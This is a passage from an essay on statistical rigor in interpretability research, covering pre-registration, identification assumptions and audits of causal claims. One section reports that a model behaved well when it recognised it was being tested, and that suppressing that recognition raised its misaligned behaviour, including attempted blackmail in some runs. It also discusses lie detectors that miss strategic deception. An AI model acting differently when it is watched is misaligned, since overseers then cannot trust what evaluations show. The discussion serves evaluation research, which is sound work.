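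Corrections also matter less when researchers measure effects precisely. Suppose the effect of ablating a head has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.1, and a head with no real effect will pass the uncorrected test if its measured effect happens to exceed about 0.2. With 100,000 independent prompts, the standard error is 0.003, and even the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.011. The largest noising effects in the indirect-object task are above 1, so chance could not plausibly produce them.

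At that precision, however, significance no longer helps researchers select heads. Most heads probably have some tiny effect on the output, so nearly all 144 might pass even after a correction for multiple comparisons. A more useful test is whether an effect is large enough to matter, and researchers can set that minimum size before they look at the results.

Corrections for multiple testing are still worthwhile when there are few independent prompts, for example because all the sentences come from a few templates, or when the number of tests is very large. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by Mahale's count, so testing all of them at the 5 per cent level would give about 1,600 false positives if none mattered.

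### Choices that new prompts cannot check

Some researchers doubt that pre-registration is worthwhile when experiments are cheap. Coffman and Niederle (2015), in *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*, made this case for economics. John Horton and colleagues made it in 2023 for experiments that use language models as stand-ins for people, which may take "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro replies that low costs make plans more necessary, because researchers can easily try many versions of an experiment and report the one that worked.

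Vaccaro illustrates this with anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across 2,430 versions of an experiment on language models that differed in the model, the wording and other choices. A researcher could pick three models that showed anchoring and present them as evidence that the effect was general.

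Fresh data and pre-registration address different kinds of error. Testing a result on new prompts can show whether it was a fluke of the original sample, but not how many other results the researcher discarded. Suppose a team tries 20 combinations of metric and ablation method, and one produces a neat circuit. That circuit may well hold up on a million new prompts, because it reflects what the network does under that combination. Readers will still be misled if the team never mentions the other 19.

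The choice of behaviour can mislead readers in the same way. If a team studies ten behaviours and publishes only the one with a small, faithful circuit, readers may conclude that small circuits are typical. A paper can also mislead by illustrating a feature with ten texts chosen from the thousands that activate it. Labels are especially easy to fit afterwards, because a researcher who has read a feature's top examples can nearly always think of a name that suits them. The label is more convincing if the researcher writes it down and then predicts which new texts will activate the feature.

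When researchers stop also matters. Confidence sequences let researchers stop taking measurements at any time, but the method doesn't correct for stopping the search for a circuit as soon as they find an appealing one.

Outsiders can check some of these choices by rerunning the experiment. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that open data and robustness analyses can serve much of the purpose of a preregistered plan. If a researcher planned one test but used another, readers need a good reason for the test used, and they can judge that reason without knowing the original plan.

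Vaccaro objects that published code reproduces only the analysis the researchers settled on, and that reviewers rarely have time to try others. Where the model is public, independent researchers can still rerun the analysis with a different metric or set of prompts, so I expect reruns to do much of what a pre-registered plan would. But a rerun cannot reveal the behaviours and labels that a team abandoned without reporting them.

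### Registered studies of network internals

In 2021, pre-registration was rare in natural language processing research. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) found that papers in the field's main archive hardly ever used the term. However, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) mentions several machine-learning workshops that accepted only pre-registered work. By 2026, several studies of neural network internals had fixed at least part of their analysis in advance.

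The most systematic proposal comes from Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It has three steps, called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. Derive a prediction from the supposed mechanism, fix it before generating the test data, and test it on models not used to develop it.
2. Intervene on the mechanism, with controls and several strengths of intervention.
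3. Check whether the claim holds in a new setting without retuning anything.

Bugaud applied these steps to a mechanism in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, and tested the prediction on 300 fresh models. Of the models the prediction flagged, 97.8 per cent were true cases, and it flagged 92.0 per cent of all true cases.

Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet thresholds fixed in advance. Readers need to know about these failures to judge the successes, because if 15 false hypotheses each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, there would be a 54 per cent chance that at least one passed. The procedure's main limitation is that it needs a population of models. Nobody can train 300 large language models to test one claim, so a study of a single large model would have to use new prompts instead.

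Mahale's multiverse study shows how a plan can help even when it contains a poor question. Mahale fixed the analysis before the main experiment and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. A log of deviations records when Mahale made each change and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. One hypothesis was that discovered and random circuits would be equally consistent, and the data rejected it.

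Another hypothesis passed its test, but the result was misleading. Mahale predicted that written statements about circuits would disagree more often than the circuits' answers to individual prompts, by at least 10 percentage points. The overall gap was 33 points, but when circuits of the same size were compared, it was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those six. Mahale reported the overall result, as the plan required, and also the breakdown by size that undermined it. Mahale has also fixed the criteria for a replication on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but has not yet run it.

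The plan is a dated version in Mahale's own public code repository. This is weaker evidence of timing than an entry in an independent registry, because authors can set the dates in their own repositories.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, recorded their predictions privately. They studied why Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, tends to answer 17 when asked for a number between 1 and 30. They selected two neurons and predicted whether raising or lowering each one's activation would favour 17 over 23. Of their 72 predictions across 18 prompts, 70 were correct, and the other two effects were smaller than the minimum they had set.

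This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had already used twelve of the prompts in choosing the neurons. On the other six, 22 of 24 predictions were correct. For one neuron, the direction of the effect was also an easy test, since a control neuron met the same prediction in 20 of 36 cases. The size of the effect is better evidence, since the chosen neuron's average effect on the twelve earlier prompts was 0.636, compared with 0.060 for the control.

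Huang and Liu also examined a prompt on which changing one neuron turned the answer from 17 to 15. They acknowledge that they picked this prompt after seeing the results. They then tried twelve new wordings. Only one met the conditions for repeating their main test of how the change spread through the network, and with that wording the answer stayed at 17. The new wordings therefore revealed a limit that the 70 correct predictions had not.

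*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), a study of how language models learn causal direction, used both a plan and held-out data, selecting attention heads and MLPs on one set of data and verifying them on another. It also lists negative results, including a relationship that appeared in 10 simulated worlds but did not hold up in 50.

### Leaving room for exploration

The main objection to pre-registration is that most interpretability research is exploratory. Researchers often don't know which behaviour or component is interesting until they have looked at many, and a plan written too early can commit them to a bad question. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) adds that if registration makes papers easier to publish, supervisors may steer students away from exploratory work.

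A pre-registered plan can contain mistakes. The plan for *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a study of how language models represent quantities, included a test in which models chose between two options. With the registered prompt format, accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the models tended to pick the option in one position. The researchers added labels to the options and used each model's normal chat format, then reported both the change and the original result.

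Thresholds can also prove too strict. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the internal representations of different models, required its code to pass six known-answer checks before any analysis of real data. The code passed four. In one of the failures, a method explained 99.78 per cent of the variation in artificial data, but the plan required 99.9 per cent. A shortfall that small would rarely justify abandoning a study.

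Researchers only need to preregister the confirmatory step. They can explore freely, write down what they think they have found, and then test it on new prompts or models. *Preregistering NLP Research* recommends this division, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements. Vaccaro also allows plans with conditional rules, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot is above 90 per cent. For many circuit studies, a page might be enough to state the behaviour, the metric, the ablation method, the smallest effect of interest and the number of alternatives already tried.

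A dishonest researcher could still run the whole experiment before registering it. This is especially easy when experiments are quick. The complete Weber's law experiment, for example, takes under 30 minutes per model on one graphics card. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot tests, but acknowledges that they could lie.

Testing on material the researchers do not yet have is a stronger safeguard. *From Plato to Aristotle* fixed its plans for three families of language models before the weights were downloaded, and file creation times confirm that the predictions were written before any of the new models were compared with each other. Researchers studying a circuit could do something similar by publishing their predictions and then asking another team to write the test prompts.

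## Requiring papers to state identification assumptions

A team can publish its predictions in advance without stating what must be true for its conclusion to follow from them. Economists expect authors to state these assumptions, such as parallel trends in a difference-in-differences study. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt this practice, but not the economists' research designs.

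### The proposal

Lin and Liu's rule covers any paper that makes a causal claim, and they treat words such as "circuit" and "mediator" as causal vocabulary. They want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
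4. For each core assumption, report a test, show how the conclusion changes if the assumption is violated, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu write in their introduction that authors should test or stress at least one core assumption, but the fourth requirement in the checklist is weaker. Authors could meet it by describing what would count against each assumption, without testing any.

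### What a patching result leaves open

The proposal depends on distinguishing validation from identification. Validation metrics measure what changed when researchers intervened. Lin and Liu use "identification" to mean explaining why that change supports one particular mechanism.

Suppose researchers patch the clean outputs of a few attention heads into a corrupted run and recover 90 per cent of the logit difference. This validates the heads' importance. Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind the further claim that these heads are the mechanism:

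- Circuit completeness: the heads account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.
- Metric sufficiency: the logit difference reflects the behaviour of interest.

All three could be false even though the patch recovered 90 per cent. A different set of heads might recover just as much, and the patched values might work through a route the model never uses on natural inputs. The model might also rank the right name above the wrong one but some other word above both.

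Lin and Liu apply their rule to the indirect-object paper, which is a poor example of undisclosed assumptions because Wang and colleagues had tested completeness and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of the test. Lin and Liu also criticise Wang and colleagues for not engaging with the parallel-pathway problem that Makelov and colleagues raised, but the Makelov paper appeared a year later, and its main evidence concerned learned directions, not whole heads.

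### Two audits of disclosure

Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one person coded ten papers that Lin and Liu had chosen from several branches of the field. No paper had a section dedicated to identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Eight abstracts implied a causal claim, and the other two made one explicitly without naming an identification strategy. Five papers used a validation metric as causal support without separating the two, three did so in part, and the two that kept them separate were both critiques of existing methods.

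The coder found a partial sensitivity analysis in three papers and no test of assumptions in the other seven. Those seven include the indirect-object paper, so at least one of these codes looks wrong.

The second audit covered 30 papers and used two independent coders, who saw only the title, the abstract and basic details such as the venue. Again they coded no paper as having a dedicated section, which Lin and Liu describe as their robust finding. But the coders didn't read the main text, so they could hardly have found such a section. The first audit provides better evidence on this point, despite its small size.

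The two coders agreed about disclosure on 57 per cent of the papers. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42 per cent, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code. The disagreement could equally reflect a vague coding rule, or how little room an abstract has for assumptions.

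Agreement was higher on whether papers substituted validation for identification (kappa 0.43). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers did so. Under the stricter rule, the count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching illusions have made researchers more careful, but these samples are too small to show it.

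Lin and Liu acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common the problem is from either audit, because they did not sample papers at random. The audits also lack a comparison with economics, where authors often discuss their assumptions under a heading such as "empirical strategy". A search for dedicated sections on identification assumptions might miss many of those discussions too. The number of papers that discussed some assumptions, six of the ten, is therefore more informative than the absence of a particular heading.

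### An audit of claim language

Joshi and colleagues examined whether the wording of claims goes beyond the evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each claim and the method behind it on Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. They recorded a gap whenever the claim was on a higher rung than the method.

They found a gap in 99 of the 185 claims they could score (53.5 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 44 to 63). The gap was one level for 76 claims and two for 23. Gaps were about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain them. Twelve of the 99 depended only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and treating these as harmless lowers the rate to 47 per cent.

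Claude Opus 4.5 classified the claims for the main results, with human oversight. Seven models, including Opus again, then classified the same claims from a fixed prompt. They found gaps in 34 to 66 per cent of claims, and Opus found them in 42 per cent the second time. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.56 for both the size of the gap and the level of the claim. For the level of the claim, Joshi and colleagues had set a minimum of 0.6 in advance. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84 per cent needed no correction.

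A more basic problem is that Joshi and colleagues apply the levels inconsistently. Their codebook puts "encodes" on the top level, so a probing study that says a model encodes grammatical number is making a claim two levels above its evidence. But their checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom level, where a probe would be sufficient evidence.

The codebook also counts the phrase "the circuit" as a one-level gap when the evidence comes from patching. Elsewhere, Joshi and colleagues write that the step from "a circuit exists" to "this is the only one" is not a mismatch of levels. The second view is right, because a counterfactual result about one circuit would not rule out another. The phrase can still overstate what the experiment shows, but the remedy is to test rival circuits.

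Joshi and colleagues describe the audit as a pilot study of how a hurried reader could misunderstand a paper. They therefore treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". They also warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

### Which assumptions identify an effect

Lin and Liu list twelve assumptions across four methods and call them all identification assumptions. They do not sort the assumptions by what would go wrong if each failed, but these differences matter when researchers can compute an effect exactly.

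| What is in doubt | Assumptions on Lin and Liu's list |
|---|---|
| The effect of the change that the researchers made | None |
| Whether the explanation is correct, complete or unique | The circuit includes every causal pathway. The patch activates no dormant circuit. The autoencoder recovers the model's true features, they are indivisible, and none is missing. The search for a causal abstraction finds a genuine match, and the match holds under intervention. The relevant information is in a few neurons or a small subspace. |
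| Whether labels and scores mean what the researchers say | The score reflects the behaviour of interest. Each feature has one meaning. Ablation removes the whole concept. The change in behaviour reflects that concept. |

In economics, a false identification assumption makes the estimated effect wrong. If employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania would not have moved in parallel without the minimum-wage increase, the estimate of its effect is biased. Most of the assumptions in the table can be false without making the estimated effect wrong. For example, Leask and colleagues found that about a third of a larger autoencoder's features were missing from a smaller one, which undermines the claim that a given feature is one of the model's own basic units. Lin and Liu cite this finding to conclude that researchers cannot justify attributing causal effects to individual features without a canonical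 set of features, but that does not follow. If adding a feature's direction to the activations raises a score by 3, it does so whether or not another autoencoder would have found that direction.

The assumption that ablation removes the whole concept is better described as an identification assumption. Suppose two neurons both register that a subject is plural, and each adds 2 to the score for a plural verb. Ablating one neuron lowers the score by exactly 2, but removing the concept would lower it by 4. A researcher who reports 2 as the effect of the concept has correctly measured the effect of one neuron but mislabeled it. Pathway exclusivity is a similar assumption when the target is a component's contribution on natural inputs, because if a patch activates a dormant circuit, the measured effect is no longer that contribution.

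Lin and Liu's list omits the assumption that the tested prompts represent the prompts the claim covers. The omission is serious because researchers rely on this assumption when they generalise to future users, and they cannot fully test it.

Economists state the parallel trends assumption partly because they cannot observe what would have happened in New Jersey without its minimum wage increase. An interpretability researcher who suspects a second neuron or a dormant pathway can often look for it, and should then report the result instead of just listing the assumption. Stating assumptions is most useful when researchers cannot test every possibility, as with rival circuits, subsets of attention heads and future prompts.

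Papers would be clearer if they reported the effect, the explanation and the label separately. For example, the denoising effect that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for head L9H9 would still be valid even if the circuit around the head were incomplete, or if "name mover" described the head's function poorly.

### What the norm achieved in the social sciences

Such a norm can spread slowly, as it has in political science. Torreblanca and colleagues found that 39 per cent of explanatory quantitative articles in 2023 still relied on statistical models without a separately stated identification strategy, down from 57 per cent in 2003. Survey experiments, which randomise what respondents read or hear, made up 44 per cent of the studies with an explicit design. Randomisation makes their main assumption easy to defend, so researchers may have adopted the norm most readily where it was easiest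 to meet. Only 16 per cent of experimental papers reported a power analysis, which calculates whether a sample is large enough to detect the expected effect.

Stating assumptions does not prevent selective reporting either. In a 2020 paper, Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes examined more than 21,000 hypothesis tests from 25 leading economics journals. They found the strongest signs of selective reporting in studies that used instrumental variables, followed by difference-in-differences, and weaker signs in randomised trials and regression discontinuity studies. Researchers who use an instrumental variable are normally expected to defend the assumption that it affects the outcome only through the treatment, yet many apparently still chose among their results. Because the paper compares research designs, it cannot establish whether selective reporting would have been worse if these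 researchers had not stated their assumptions.

Economists and political scientists began stating their assumptions at the same time as they adopted better research designs, so any improvement in reliability is hard to attribute to disclosure. Lin and Liu propose that mechanistic interpretability adopt only the disclosure. The best argument for their rule is therefore that readers can challenge an assumption more easily once the authors have stated it.

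### Judging methods by practical success

Some researchers would rather judge interpretability methods by what the methods can do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains why their team moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a goal involving future ones.

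Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers derived a vector for this recognition from one pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, and the researchers did not need a full account of the model's mechanisms.

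The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations. The team says it learned far more from practical tasks. For example, it expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, and they mostly did not. A list of assumptions would not have revealed that failure, which is a serious objection to relying on disclosure.

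*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move by Anthropic's interpretability team, from trying to fully understand networks towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two reasons for the move are newer models' ability to do more of their reasoning without writing it down and the growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved. Such an investigation ends in a causal claim about a particular incident, so researchers doing practical work still have to defend causal claims.

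Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could do perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of their post, warns that proxy and goal become more likely to diverge in this way as researchers optimise for the proxy.

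The 8 per cent figure for Sonnet estimates how the model would behave outside a test only if the vector changed its behaviour solely by suppressing its recognition of tests. Instrumental variables require a similar assumption. If the vector also made the model more harmful in some other way, the estimate would be too high. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. They also report that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, so the result depends on the choice of vector. A useful disclosure would include this assumption, the results with random vectors of the same size, and an explanation of how a side effect would change the estimate.

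Joshi and colleagues go further and describe the need for a reason as a requirement for identifiability, but the reason can be empirical, such as success across several models and kinds of prompt. Nanda and colleagues already recommend testing on different data and asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, so the two positions are closer than they appear.

Basic research often has no obvious proxy task. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Without a practical result, readers depend more on seeing which assumptions the researchers made and how they tested them.

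### The risk of boilerplate

Lin and Liu recognise that authors might fill the new section with stock phrases, and they want guidance that helps reviewers spot perfunctory answers. But they also provide templates for authors to copy, which may encourage such answers. Researchers could write in any patching paper that they assume no parallel circuit is active, and that evidence of one would count against their claim. This would satisfy the fourth requirement without telling readers anything about the model.

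Authors could also avoid the rule by changing their wording. Lin and Liu exempt papers that frame their claims descriptively, so a team could write that a head "is involved in" a behaviour instead of writing that it "causes" the behaviour. Many readers would draw the same conclusion from either phrase.

In registered economics trials, detailed plans seemed to matter more than registration alone, which suggests that a disclosure rule should ask for specifics. The rule could require each paper to report the result of a particular test and how it affects the claim, so that other teams couldn't copy the statement into their own papers. For example, Wang and colleagues could have written that removing the worst set of heads produced a discrepancy of 3.09, so their circuit does not reliably predict how GPT-2 small responds to damage.
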